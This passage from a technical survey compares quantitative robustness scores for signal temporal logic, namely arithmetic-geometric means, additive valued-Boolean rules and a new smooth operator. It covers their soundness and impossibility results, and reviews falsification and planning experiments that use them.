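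In the long version, each combination scores its smallest margin, and "or" takes the largest of these scores. The standard score of such a requirement would therefore be the τ-th largest margin in the window, with τ counted in samples. This is the maximum when τ = 1, as in "eventually", and the minimum when τ equals the number of samples, as in "always". The score has the correct sign, and it keeps the perturbation guarantee because shifting every margin by at most δ shifts the τ-th largest by at most δ.

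But the score is still the margin of a single time step. Suppose a condition must hold for three of five steps. Margins of 4, 4, −1, −1 and −1 give the same score, −1, as margins of 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, although the first trajectory needs only one more good step and the second needs two. If an optimiser uses only this score, adding the second good step brings no improvement, even though the requirement is about the number of good steps.

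## Means that keep the sign correct

A plain average used to score "always" can be positive for a trajectory that breaks the requirement. The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) score of Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta avoids this error. A program first checks whether the trajectory meets a formula, then uses the result to choose which average to take.

### The AGM formulas

Mehdipour and colleagues apply the score to their normalised variables, which run from −1 to 1. The condition s ≥ c then scores (s − c)/2, so every score also lies between −1 and 1. "True" scores 1, and "not" reverses the sign. For n subformulas with scores η₁, …, ηₙ, the other rules are:

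| Operator | Case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "and" | every score is above 0 | ( (1 + η₁) × … × (1 + ηₙ) )^(1/n) − 1 |
| "and" | some score is 0 or below | ( min(η₁, 0) + … + min(ηₙ, 0) ) / n |
| "or" | some score is above 0 | ( max(η₁, 0) + … + max(ηₙ, 0) ) / n |
| "or" | every score is 0 or below | 1 − ( (1 − η₁) × … × (1 − ηₙ) )^(1/n) |

"Always" applies the "and" rule to the scores at all time steps in its window, and "eventually" applies the "or" rule to them. The papers on AGM give no formula for "until".

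For example, scores of 0.2 and 1 give √(1.2 × 2) − 1, about 0.55, under "and", where min would give 0.2. They give 0.6 under "or", where max would give 1. Scores of −0.6 and 0.4 give −0.3 under "and", because the rule counts the positive score as 0 but still divides by two.

The case split keeps the sign correct. If every score in an "and" is positive, the product exceeds 1 and the result is positive. If any score is negative, the result is an average of zero or negative numbers, with at least one below zero, so it is negative. The "or" rule mirrors this, and Mehdipour and colleagues extend the argument to whole formulas by working up from the single conditions.

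Their theorem has a small exception when a score is exactly zero. Suppose "eventually s ≥ c" covers two steps with scores of 0 and −0.9. The condition holds at the first step because s equals c, but the "or" rule gives 1 − √1.9, about −0.38. The usual identity between "always φ" and "not eventually not φ" also fails at zero. If φ scores 0 and 0.9, the first formula scores 0 and the second 0.38. Min-max robustness gives 0 in all these cases. A search will rarely land on such a point.

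### Why "always" and "eventually" use different means

In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour and colleagues argue that each operator needs a mean suited to its meaning. An arithmetic mean suits "eventually" because one good step is enough, and a high value at one step has a large effect on the mean. "Always" needs every step to be good, so a geometric mean fits better. It is lower when its terms are uneven, so it should penalise a trajectory that comes close to failing at one step.

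The penalty is weak, however, because the rule adds 1 to every score before multiplying. The gradient weight of term i in a satisfied "and" or "always" is

∂η/∂ηᵢ = (1 + η) / ( n(1 + ηᵢ) ).

Since 1 + ηᵢ lies between 1 and 2, the step closest to failure has at most twice the weight of the safest step. With scores of 0.02 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.39 and the arithmetic mean is 0.46, so both means mostly reflect the safe step.

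While a formula is violated, each violated term in an "and" has a weight of 1/n and each satisfied term has a weight of zero. Improving any violated term therefore raises the total, even if another term is much worse, so a search can work on several violations at once, which it cannot do with the exact minimum.

### Trajectories that min-max cannot separate

Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate the score with three trajectories that must exceed 0.5 at some step from 1 to 4. Each one has a best margin of 0.5, so min-max robustness gives all three a score of 0.5. AGM gives 0.5 to the trajectory that keeps this margin for all four steps, 0.25 to the one that keeps it for two, and 0.125 to the one that has it at a single step. (These published values leave out the division by two in the definition of a condition's score. Including it would halve all three.)

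They read the rule for "eventually" as a request to satisfy the condition "as early as possible and for as long as possible". Only "for as long as possible" follows from the formula, because an average ignores the order of its terms. A robot that spends the first two steps in a region scores the same as one that spends the last two steps there. As with cumulative robustness, arriving early raises the score only if the robot then remains in the region.

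A second example uses "always above 0.5" over five steps. A trajectory with a margin of 0.5 at every step scores 0.5 under both methods. A trajectory with a margin of 0.1 at one step and 0.5 at the other four scores 0.1 under min-max and 0.41 under AGM. A trajectory with a margin of 0.1 at every step scores 0.1 under both. AGM separates the last two trajectories, which could be useful if an engineer wants as much clearance as possible over the whole run, but a disturbance of slightly more than 0.1 at the wrong moment makes either one fail.

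### Is a disturbance smaller than the score harmless?

Under min-max robustness, a trajectory with a positive score η still meets its requirement after any perturbation up to η. AGM does not give this guarantee for "always", although Mehdipour and colleagues claim that it does.

An "always" requirement over two steps that score 0.02 and 0.9 has an AGM score of √(1.02 × 1.9) − 1, or about 0.39. Yet a disturbance that lowers the first step's score by 0.05 takes it to −0.03 and breaks the requirement. Because of the division by two, the first step's margin in the rescaled variable is 0.04, so a disturbance of 0.05 in that variable is also enough to break the requirement.

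Whenever the terms of a satisfied "and" or "always" differ, their geometric mean is larger than the smallest term, so the score overstates the disturbance that the trajectory can tolerate. The longer version of the paper describes a planned route as keeping a distance of |η| from an obstacle, but a positive AGM score does not guarantee that distance.

The claim holds for a satisfied formula that contains only "or" and "eventually", with "not" applied only to single conditions. An average of the positive parts cannot exceed the largest part, so the AGM score of such a formula is at most the min-max score computed from the same condition scores. The min-max guarantee therefore covers any disturbance smaller than the AGM score.

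Mehdipour and colleagues argue for the claim using an "eventually" requirement, and their argument is correct for that case. An AGM score of 0.1 over four steps requires either a margin of 0.1 at all four or a larger margin at fewer of them. If only one step is good, its margin has to be 0.4. The problem is that the paper then applies the conclusion to all formulas, including those for plans that must always avoid an obstacle.

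For violated formulas, the operators swap roles. If an "always" requirement scores −r, at least one step misses its condition by r or more, so no disturbance smaller than r can make the trajectory satisfy the requirement. The score of a violated "eventually" doesn't guarantee this. If its two steps score −0.02 and −0.9, its score is −0.39, but a shift of 0.05 would satisfy it.

### The jump at the boundary

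In the "always" example with scores of 0.02 and 0.9, the AGM score approaches √1.9 − 1, about 0.38, as the first score falls towards zero. When the first score reaches zero, the rule for violated formulas applies and the AGM score drops to 0. It then declines gradually as the first score falls further below zero.

The score is discontinuous at these boundaries, which is a more serious problem than the lack of smoothness that Mehdipour and colleagues mention. A monitor can report 0.38 when the trajectory is about to fail, whereas the minimum would have shrunk to zero along with the margin.

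For synthesis, the jump is in a helpful direction, because a plan gains 0.38 as soon as it becomes correct. But a gradient describes only the slope, so a gradient search cannot detect the jump until it crosses the boundary. After that, the gradient only slightly favours widening the narrowest margin. With scores of 0.001 and 0.9, adding 0.1 to the first raises the combined score by about 0.067, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it by about 0.036. If the second is much easier to improve, the optimiser will improve it and leave the first near zero.

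A geometric mean without the added 1 would fall continuously to zero as its smallest term does. Uzun and colleagues' measure does this when its smoothing constant is small, but its gradient then shrinks near the boundary.

### Brief violations count for little

Even when a score has the correct sign, an optimiser can still accept a short violation while it searches. In the earlier example, a robot could take a shortcut through an obstacle. With the margins divided by 10 to fit the range of the AGM score, the safe run has a goal score of −0.3, while the colliding run has a goal score of −0.25 and a collision score of −0.2. We assume that each run has 20 steps and, for simplicity, that its goal score is the same at every step.

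The safe run scores (0 − 0.3)/2 = −0.15. If the other run is inside the obstacle for all 20 steps, it scores (−0.2 − 0.25)/2 = −0.225, so the search picks the safe run. But "always" averages a violation over the whole window, so a collision that lasts one step contributes only −0.2/20 = −0.01. The colliding run then scores (−0.01 − 0.25)/2 = −0.13, and the search picks it instead. With these numbers, the two runs tie when the collision lasts five steps.

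Min-max robustness scores the colliding run higher however long the collision lasts. AGM improves on this only for long collisions, even though one step inside a wall may damage a robot as badly as five. A longer mission makes this worse, since each step then counts for less in the average.

### Brackets change the score

An engineer can write "p and q and r" as one "and" with three parts or as two nested "ands". The verdict is the same, but the AGM score may differ. With scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 for p, q and r, the possibilities are:

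| Formula | AGM score |
|---|---|
| p ∧ q ∧ r, all at once | (1.2 × 1.2 × 2)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.42 |
| (p ∧ q) ∧ r | √(1.2 × 2) − 1 ≈ 0.55 |
| p ∧ (q ∧ r) | √(1.2 × 1.55) − 1 ≈ 0.36 |

Each "and" gives equal weight to its direct parts, so r gets as much weight as p and q together in the second row, and p gets the larger share in the third. The rule is idempotent ("p and p" scores the same as p), and the order of two parts makes no difference. Mehdipour and colleagues prove both properties but do not list associativity, which would make brackets irrelevant.

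Grouping conditions doesn't change the AGM score if the groups are the same size. "Always (p and q)" scores the same as "always p and always q", and splitting an "always" into two halves of equal length also leaves the score unchanged. Unequal groups, which are common in practice, give conditions unequal weight. If a mission combines a bracket of ten safety conditions with a single delivery condition, the delivery condition gets half the weight. Adding a part that is always true also changes the score. For example, adding "and true" to a formula that scores 0.2 raises its score to 0.55.

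The writer of a formula therefore has to choose how to group its conditions. Conditions that should count equally have to be written as one flat list. A program that simplifies formulas before scoring them could change which trajectory an optimiser returns.

### Route planning with AGM

Mehdipour and colleagues tested the score on the route-planning problem for which an exact min-max solver had found two different best routes. The robot had to visit two regions in sequence and avoid an obstacle. The exact solver used mixed-integer programming with 95 continuous and 70 binary variables. It could handle only linear motion, so the team replaced the robot's steering equations with a linear model.

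The AGM experiment used gradient ascent on the original equations, with at most 300 iterations. The search found a route with a score of 0.138 and improved it to 0.144. On the improved route, the robot was in the first region at steps 9 and 10 instead of only step 10, and it passed closer to the centres of the regions. Gradient ascent finds local optima, so 0.144 may not be the highest possible score.

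This experiment shows what the AGM objective rewards, but it can't show that AGM produces safer plans, because the paper does not give the min-max scores of the AGM routes and the two methods planned for different models of the robot. The paper also does not report running times for this comparison.

A second task compared AGM with the log-sum-exp approximation at a sharpness of 10. The robot had to visit one of two regions within steps 1 to 5 and a third within steps 6 to 10, again avoiding an obstacle. The log-sum-exp plan spent one step in each of two regions, at steps 4 and 10. The AGM plan spent steps 3 and 4 in one region and steps 8 to 10 in the other. Since both methods used gradient ascent, the extra time in the regions comes from the change of score.

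In the third test, the robot had to visit two regions that were each 1 unit wide. The log-sum-exp plan passed through the centre of each region at a single step, which gives an exact min-max score of 0.5, the highest possible. The AGM plan also reached both centres and stayed for two steps in the first region and three in the second. Mehdipour and colleagues then added random noise to the control inputs of both plans, at several noise levels, over 100 simulations. The log-sum-exp plan failed in 58 percent of the runs and the AGM plan in an average of 41 percent.

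If each figure comes from 100 runs, the difference of 17 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The task had no obstacle and contained only "eventually" requirements joined by "and", which longer stays make less likely to fail. A similar test with an "always" requirement would show whether the higher average clearance makes up for giving less weight to the narrowest point.

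Other groups have had less success with AGM as a search objective. It came last in the comparison by Gilpin and colleagues, who ran it in different software, and it led to fewer feasible solutions than min-max robustness in the learning experiment by Varnai and Dimarogonas.

### The continuous-time version

A plan can avoid an obstacle at every sampled step and still pass through it between two steps. Mehdipour and colleagues therefore extended AGM to continuous time and called the result the arithmetic-geometric integral mean (AGIM). "And" and "or" keep their formulas. For "always" and "eventually" over a window from a to b, integrals replace the sums and products:

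| Operator | Requirement met | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| "always" | exp( 1/(b − a) × ∫ ln(1 + η(τ)) dτ ) − 1 | 1/(b − a) × ∫ min(η(τ), 0) dτ |
| "eventually" | 1/(b − a) × ∫ max(η(τ), 0) dτ | 1 − exp( 1/(b − a) × ∫ ln(1 − η(τ)) dτ ) |

The logarithm turns a product into a sum, which has an integral as its continuous counterpart. The exponential then reverses the logarithm.

Their example compares a brief and a long overshoot with the same peak. The AGIM score depends on the area above the threshold, so the long overshoot scores much higher. They add that sampling fewer than 15 times a second would miss the brief overshoot. A continuous score avoids this error only if the simulation is fine enough to contain the peak.

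A very short violation has a very small area. For a continuous signal the score is still negative, because a signal that drops below zero stays there for at least a short interval. But the score may be so close to zero that a designer has to rely on its sign and ignore its size.

Mehdipour and colleagues used the continuous score to plan for two simulated vehicles that were steering towards each other. Each had to visit its own region between 5 and 15 seconds, and both had to visit a shared region between 15 and 20 seconds. The first vehicle stayed in its region from 7.35 to 12.9 seconds, and the second from 8.9 to 14.2. With an obstacle added, the first vehicle reached the shared region at 18.2 seconds instead of 16.35 and did not get to its centre. The researchers did not run the min-max score on this problem, so the stays again illustrate the objective but don't measure its advantage over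 min-max.

### A search for faults in an automatic transmission

The falsification test compared the continuous score directly with min-max on a simulated car with limits on engine speed and road speed. The search chose six throttle settings between 0 and 80, each lasting five seconds.

In the min-max run, the engine violation had masked the speed violation. Minimising AGIM produced a run in which both violations were more severe over the whole period, but the search took longer:

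| | Min-max | AGIM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to the first violation | 23 s | 27 s |
| Iterations to the first violation | 4 | 7 |
| Score evaluations to the first violation | 35 | 56 |
| Mean time to the lowest score | 49 s | 54 s |
| Iterations to the lowest score | 14 | 20 |
| Time to compute one score | 0.34 ms | 0.41 ms |

An engineer who only wants to know whether the system can fail would therefore do slightly better with min-max. AGIM is more useful for ranking failures by overall severity, the purpose Mehdipour and colleagues emphasise.

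The two scores also differed in scaling, because AGIM used normalised variables and the min-max score compared raw margins in rpm and speed. An engine that exceeds its limit by several hundred rpm will almost always outweigh a speed violation of 20 or 30 units, so masking caused by the difference in units explains at least part of the result. With normalised variables, the minimum would still depend on one variable at a time, but that variable might have been the speed. Running min-max on normalised variables would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of scaling.

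### Valued Booleans and the additive rules

In *Using Valued Booleans to Find Simpler Counterexamples in Random Testing*, Claessen, Smallbone and colleagues (2018) kept the sign correct in a different way. Their work built on QuickCheck, a tool that tests software on random inputs and then simplifies any input that causes a failure. To do the same for physical systems, they needed to measure how severe each failure is, and they wanted the tester to decide what "severe" means.

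A valued Boolean pairs a verdict, true or false, with a size of at least zero. Ordinary logic determines the verdict, so the tester's formula for the size cannot make it wrong. This also solves the problem at zero, because "true with size 0" and "false with size 0" are different values.

*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* applies the idea to falsification and offers two sets of rules for the size. One is essentially min-max robustness. The other is the additive semantics, with these rules for two subformulas of sizes x and y:

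| Verdicts | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|
| both true | true, 1/(1/x + 1/y) | true, x + y |
| first false, second true | false, x | true, y |
| both false | false, x + y | false, 1/(1/x + 1/y) |

The expression 1/(1/x + 1/y) is the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. When an "and" is true, a test could break either part, so both should count, and the weaker part should count more. When an "and" is false, repairing it requires fixing both parts, so the shortfalls add up.

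The resistor formula gives much more weight to the weaker part than AGM does. If z is the result, the weight of x is (z/x)². For the pair of scores from the disturbance test, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for "and" | Score | Weight of the 0.02 term | Weight of the 0.9 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| AGM | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Additive | 0.0196 | 0.96 | 0.0005 |

The additive "and" of two true parts is always below their minimum, so it never overstates how much disturbance they can take. Bracketing doesn't change the result, so the scores 0.2, 0.2 and 1 give 1/(5 + 5 + 1), about 0.09, in every grouping. But repetition does change it. The score of "p and p" is half the size of p's score if p is true and twice the size if p is false. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* conjectures that any rule whose result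 depends on every part must also depend on brackets, order or repetition.

### Additive "always" and the length of time

"Always" multiplies the size of each false value by the length of a time step, divides the size of each true value by that length, and then combines all the time steps with the additive "and". Without this correction, simulating the same movement with shorter time steps would change its score. If the condition is false throughout the window, the size is the integral of the shortfall. If it is true throughout, the size is 1 divided by the integral of 1/margin.

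Dividing by the length of a step removes the guarantee for "always". In a ten-second run where the margin is 5 except for one step of 0.01 seconds, where it is 0.1, the integral of 1/margin is about 2.1. This gives a size of 0.48, almost five times the smallest margin. Changing the time unit from seconds to milliseconds also divides the size of a true "always" by 1000 but leaves a condition at a single moment unchanged, which changes their relative weight in an "and" that joins them.

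For falsification the important question is whether the rules rank passing runs by how close they are to failing. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* gives graphs of cases where the additive rules help and where they mislead. The following 60-second runs reproduce the pattern:

| Margins during the run | Min-max | Additive |
|---|---|---|
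| 3 for 59 s, 1 for 1 s | 1 | 0.0484 |
| 3 for 58 s, 1 for 2 s | 1 | 0.0469 |
| 6 for 40 s, 3 for 19 s, 0.2 for 1 s | 0.2 | 0.0556 |

The second run spends an extra second near failure, which lowers only the additive score. The third run comes closest to failing, but its long safe stretch raises its additive score above those of the other two, so a search that minimises the additive score would discard the most promising run.

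The paper also changes implication so that, in "if p then q", a tester can multiply the size of p's score by a constant. This steers the search towards making p true before making q false. It is a manual remedy for masking by units and, like normalisation, depends on choosing a sensible constant.

### Additive scores in falsification tests

The experiments compared min-max, additive and constant scores. The constant score was 100 for every run that met the requirement and −100 for every run that broke it, so it gave the optimiser no guidance. Each search ran at most 1000 simulations and used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and accepts some that worsen the score. The table gives the number of successful searches out of 20 for some of the tests.

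| Behaviour to find | Min-max | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: engine stays below 2000 rpm for 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Transmission: car reaches fourth gear within 4.5 s | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Transmission: car changes gear again within 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Transmission: speed exceeds 85 within 10 s, engine below 4500 rpm | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Transmission: requirement with five timed gear conditions | 4 | 15 | 4 |
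| Transmission: engine reaches 3500 rpm in fourth gear at a throttle of 45 to 50 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Fuel control: air-fuel ratio is at least 17% off target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Fuel control: same error shortly after the throttle changes | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Signal converter: a variable leaves its range, inputs up to ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Signal converter: same, inputs up to ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Switched system: output turns negative, threshold 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 20 |

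The clearest gains are on two transmission requirements with several parts. One has five gear conditions, and the paper attributes its gain to the search receiving information about every condition at once. The other, tested at 3500 rpm, combines gear, throttle and engine speed. Under min-max, an engine-speed margin in the hundreds or thousands can hide the throttle margin. The additive "or" sums the margins of the true alternatives, so the smaller ones still affect the score. Scaling the implications may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

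The additive rules did worse than min-max on the fuel-control model. Even with a permitted error of 16 percent, where nearly every search succeeded, they needed a mean of 589 simulations, compared with 313 for min-max. A single large deviation violates that requirement, so a plausible reason is that scoring the rest of the run draws the search away from the peak. The additive rules also did clearly worse on repeated gear changes within one second, where even the constant score outperformed them.

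The signal converter shows how much the results depend on the system. It has three variables that must stay between −1 and 1, and the third is by far the easiest to push out of range. The paper suggests that information about the other two dilutes the useful information about the third. This fits the result for the widest input range, where min-max won by 20 to 12. But for the narrowest range, the additive rules won by 20 to 12 and the constant score matched them, so dilution cannot be the whole explanation.

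The switched system is designed to mislead the search. Its output turns negative only if both inputs exceed the threshold, but elsewhere the output falls as the inputs get smaller. Both informative scores therefore lead the search away from the fault, while the search with the constant score found it every time.

Differences of two or three successes out of 20 could be chance. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* lists the combined speed and engine requirement as one where min-max clearly performs better, but its results do not support this. The additive rules succeeded more often with the 10-second limit. With a 12-second limit, both methods always succeeded, and min-max needed a mean of 154 simulations, compared with 183 for the additive rules.

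The search found no run that reached fourth gear within 4 seconds, whichever score it used. Akazaki and Hasuo's averaged formula, which gave credit for reaching the gear late, usually succeeded on that requirement, although in a different toolbox. The additive rules can combine only the margins already in the original requirement, and these are the same for every run that stays out of fourth gear for the whole window.

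## What any "and" operator can and cannot satisfy

Each replacement for min-max robustness has a drawback. AGM keeps the sign correct but jumps at the boundary, log-sum-exp is smooth but can get the sign wrong, and the additive rules count a repeated condition twice. To find out whether a better formula could avoid these drawbacks, Varnai and Dimarogonas listed the properties a score should have to serve as a reward for a learning algorithm, and proved that some desirable properties are incompatible.

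### One operator determines the whole score

The scores considered here change sign under "not", as usual, and obey De Morgan's laws, as verdicts do. If an "and" whose parts score ρ₁ to ρₙ has the score A(ρ₁, …, ρₙ), then an "or" of the same parts has the score −A(−ρ₁, …, −ρₙ), because "p or q" means the same as "not (not p and not q)". "Always" is an "and" over the time steps in its window, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. A designer therefore only has to choose A, and choosing the minimum gives min-max robustness.

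Discrete average space robustness and cumulative robustness fall outside this scheme because each changes one temporal operator without making the matching change to its counterpart. AGM fits it, but the paper misprints the AGM rule for a violated "and". The printed formula averages the positive parts, max(ρᵢ, 0), but the original averages the negative parts, min(ρᵢ, 0). For scores of −0.6 and 0.4, the printed formula gives 0.2 instead of −0.3, which would mean the violated requirement is satisfied. The mistake probably did not affect the experiments, because the paper lists AGM as sound and plots a violated "and" on an axis marked −1 and −0.5, which fits only the original formula. All AGM values below use the original.

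### The list of desired properties

| Property | What it requires of A |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The sign of the score matches the verdict |
| Idempotence and commutativity | A(ρ, …, ρ) = ρ, and the order of the terms makes no difference |
| Weak smoothness | A is continuous, and its gradient is continuous wherever a single term is the lowest |
| Shadow-lifting | When all terms equal the same nonzero ρ, ∂A/∂ρᵢ > 0 for every i |
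| Min/max bounds | A lies between the lowest and the highest term |
| Scale-invariance | Multiplying every term by α ≥ 0 multiplies A by α |

Scale-invariance is useful when the designer doesn't know in advance how large the margins will be. It doesn't prevent masking caused by differences in units, because it covers only the case where every margin changes by the same factor.

The minimum is weakly smooth under Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition as worded, although they mark it as lacking both weak smoothness and shadow-lifting. Wherever one term is strictly the lowest, the minimum equals that term, and its gradient is constant nearby. Shadow-lifting is therefore the only property on their list that the minimum lacks. AGM lacks weak smoothness, because of its jump, and scale-invariance, because it adds 1 to each score before multiplying.

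### No operator is sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere

The list asks only for weak smoothness because full smoothness is impossible. The proof needs just two terms, a and b:

1. Hold b at some positive value. When a is positive, both parts hold, so soundness rules out a negative score. When a is negative, it rules out a positive score. A smooth function is continuous, so A(0, b) = 0.
2. This is true for every positive b, however small. The score therefore stays at 0 as b moves away from 0, and the slope of A with respect to b at the point (0, 0) is 0.
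3. The same argument with a and b exchanged shows that the slope with respect to a is also 0 there.
4. If both slopes are 0 and A is smooth, raising both terms from 0 to a small ε changes the score by much less than ε. The ratio A(ε, ε)/ε tends to 0.
5. Idempotence says that A(ε, ε) = ε, so the ratio is always 1. This is a contradiction.

The three properties conflict only where both scores are zero, but no formula can avoid the conflict, so a designer has to give up at least one of them. Min-max robustness is not smooth, and log-sum-exp is neither sound nor idempotent. The generalised-mean measure of Uzun and colleagues is sound and has a continuous gradient, so it can't be idempotent. With their smoothing constant ε set to 0.01, two scores of 0.1 combine to about 0.019 instead of 0.1. Steps 2 and 3 also show that the gradient of every sound and smooth score is zero where both scores are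 zero, so a gradient search has almost no direction to follow when both parts are about to become true.

### Masking returns at the boundary

Weak smoothness also has a drawback when one term is close to zero and all the others are positive, so that the trajectory is about to start or stop meeting the requirement. By the argument in step 1, the score is 0 when that term is 0, whatever positive values the others take, so small changes in the others have no effect at that point.

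The bounds then constrain the score's slope with respect to the critical term. Near zero, the score is never lower than the term. Its slope from the right is therefore at least 1, and its slope from the left, where both are negative, is at most 1. Weak smoothness requires the two slopes to be equal, so both are exactly 1.

These are the slopes of the minimum, so any operator that is sound, weakly smooth and bounded completely masks the other parts at the point where the verdict changes. AGM avoids this only because its score jumps there.

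With scale-invariance added, every operator that has all the listed properties sometimes lowers the score when one term improves. Scale-invariance means that A(0.01, 1) must equal 0.01 × A(1, 100), so an operator's behaviour near zero determines its behaviour when one term is far larger than the other. Varnai and Dimarogonas use this to show that if one term stays at −1 while the other grows without limit, the score must tend to −1. But when both terms are −1, shadow-lifting requires that raising one of them raises the score above −1. The score must therefore rise and later fall as that term grows.

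### An operator with all the listed properties

Varnai and Dimarogonas then construct such an operator. Let ρmin be the lowest term, and let gᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρmin)/|ρmin| be the gap between term i and the lowest term, measured in units of the lowest term's size. Each term gets the weight exp(−νgᵢ), where ν is a positive parameter. The score is

- for ρmin > 0, the weighted average of the terms ρᵢ,
- for ρmin < 0, the weighted average of the values ρmin × exp(−gᵢ),
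- for ρmin = 0, zero.

The factor exp(−gᵢ) keeps the sign correct by replacing each term with a negative number between ρmin and the term itself, so a large positive term can't outweigh a violation. The operator is scale-invariant because the gaps are relative. When all n terms are equal, its slope with respect to each is 1/n.

As ν grows, the weight of every term above the lowest one tends to zero, and the operator approaches the minimum. The table shows the score of an "and" with one part fixed at −1 while the other improves.

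| Other part | Minimum | AGM | New, ν = 1 | New, ν = 3 | New, ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.955 | −0.960 | −0.974 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.868 | −0.924 | −0.994 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.830 | −0.970 | −1.000 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.897 | −0.998 | −1.000 |

At ν = 3, the score peaks when the second part is at about −0.63. Improving the second part from −0.6 to 0 lowers the score from −0.924 to −0.970, so a gradient search would push it back into violation until the first part improves. Varnai and Dimarogonas see a benefit in this, because the operator rewards small increases more than very large ones and the terms therefore tend to rise together.

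Shadow-lifting constrains an operator only where the terms are tied, and the new operator gives very little weight to terms well above the lowest one. For an "always" with one step at 0.1 and four at 0.8, each 0.8 step has less than a thousandth of the 0.1 step's weight even at ν = 1, and the score is 0.1025. At ν = 3, the score is indistinguishable from 0.1.

This closeness to the minimum preserves part of the perturbation guarantee. A positive score can exceed the lowest term, but at ν = 3 the excess is at most 9 percent of that term for an "and" with two parts and 88 percent for an "always" over 100 steps. Both limits are inversely proportional to ν, so at ν = 30 they are 0.9 and 8.8 percent.

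### Why shadow-lifting rules out associativity

Associativity, which makes brackets irrelevant, is deliberately left off the list. If brackets and order don't matter, equal terms can be grouped, and idempotence reduces each group to a single term. An "and" whose parts score 1, 1 and 1 + ε then gets the same score, A(1, 1 + ε), as one whose parts score 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε.

But two parts of the second "and" have improved, and only one part of the first. Raising all three terms by ε raises the score by ε, and commutativity makes the three slopes at a tie equal, so each slope is 1/3 if the operator is smooth there. For small ε, the first score is then about 1 + ε/3 and the second about 1 + 2ε/3, so they differ. This proves the conjecture from the work on valued Booleans about brackets, order and repetition for operators that are smooth at ties.

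For this reason, the results of both AGM and the new operator depend on how the scores are bracketed. At ν = 3, the new operator combines scores of 1, 1 and 1.1 into 1.027 as a flat list, 1.043 with the two 1s in a bracket, and 1.020 with a 1 and the 1.1 in a bracket.

The same conflict arises in machine learning, where differentiable logics turn a logical requirement into a loss function for training a neural network. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove which laws each logic satisfies. The paper covers the minimum, the product of truth values between 0 and 1, the sum of shortfalls in a logic called DL2, and the new operator. The other rows of the table follow from the formulas in earlier sections.

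| Rule for "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| Sum of shortfalls (DL2) | no | yes | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | no | yes | yes |
| Additive rules for valued Booleans | no | yes | yes |
| AGM | yes | no | yes |
| New operator | yes | no | yes |

The choice depends on how engineers produce and process their formulas. Idempotence matters more if a program generates the formulas and may repeat a condition, while associativity matters more if software regroups the conditions before scoring.

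*Logic of Differentiable Logics*, a 2023 catalogue, lists the new operator as unsound, while Affeldt and colleagues prove it sound for formulas without "not". Neither result contradicts the proof that its score has the correct sign. The 2024 definition of soundness requires only that a formula be true if its score equals that of "true". For the new operator, the score of "true" is +∞, so the soundness theorem doesn't cover finite positive scores.

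In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) tried to fit these logics into residuated lattices, the standard algebra for logics with degrees of truth. Such an algebra needs an associative "and" with a matching "implies". They give a machine-checked proof that the new operator converges to the minimum as ν tends to infinity, and sound rules of deduction for that limit and for DL2. They argue that a comparable system of deduction is unlikely to exist for finite ν.

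### The learning experiment

Varnai and Dimarogonas used ν = 3 in their learning experiment with the robot that keeps visiting two regions. The robot has a top speed of 1 and starts midway between two circles of radius 0.2, whose centres are about 1.41 apart. From every moment in the first 6 seconds, it must reach each circle within the next 4 seconds. The learning algorithm tries random variations of the current controller and moves towards those with a lower objective, which combines control effort with a penalty for a negative score.

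The search can settle on an infeasible route, which requires the robot to cover 1.11 units in one second. In the guided runs, a feedback controller pushed the robot towards the circles on a preset schedule. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found the feasible route.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
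| New operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The new operator's speed advantage of 20 to 25 percent counts only successful runs. Without guidance, it failed to find the feasible route six more times than min-max did. If the two scores were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time, so this is at best suggestive evidence that shadow-lifting makes an unguided search less reliable. Under weak guidance, AGM succeeded in only 7 of 25 runs while the other scores never failed, a difference far too large to be chance.

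Varnai and Dimarogonas attribute AGM's infeasible routes to its large reward for improving individual terms. The violated "and" in the earlier table is consistent with this, since improving one part from −1 to 0 halves AGM's shortfall but barely changes the new operator's. They attribute AGM's slow progress, even in successful runs, to a learning algorithm that handles jumps in the cost function poorly.

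Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because AGM differs from the new operator in both respects. Running the new operator at ν = 1, where it is more generous but still continuous, would have helped to separate them. Neither explanation predicts AGM's drop from 12 successful runs to 7 under weak guidance, although that drop could be chance.

The learner's target, a score of at least 0.05, may also have put AGM at a disadvantage. If the target applied to each score's own value, it was much harder to reach with AGM, which averages "eventually" over the whole window. A robot that crosses a circle at full speed is inside for 0.4 of the 4 seconds, with a mean margin of 0.1, so its AGM score is only about 0.01. The experiment also covers only one task, with two regions, and one learning algorithm, and Varnai and Dimarogonas call the results preliminary.

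### General conditions for a correct sign

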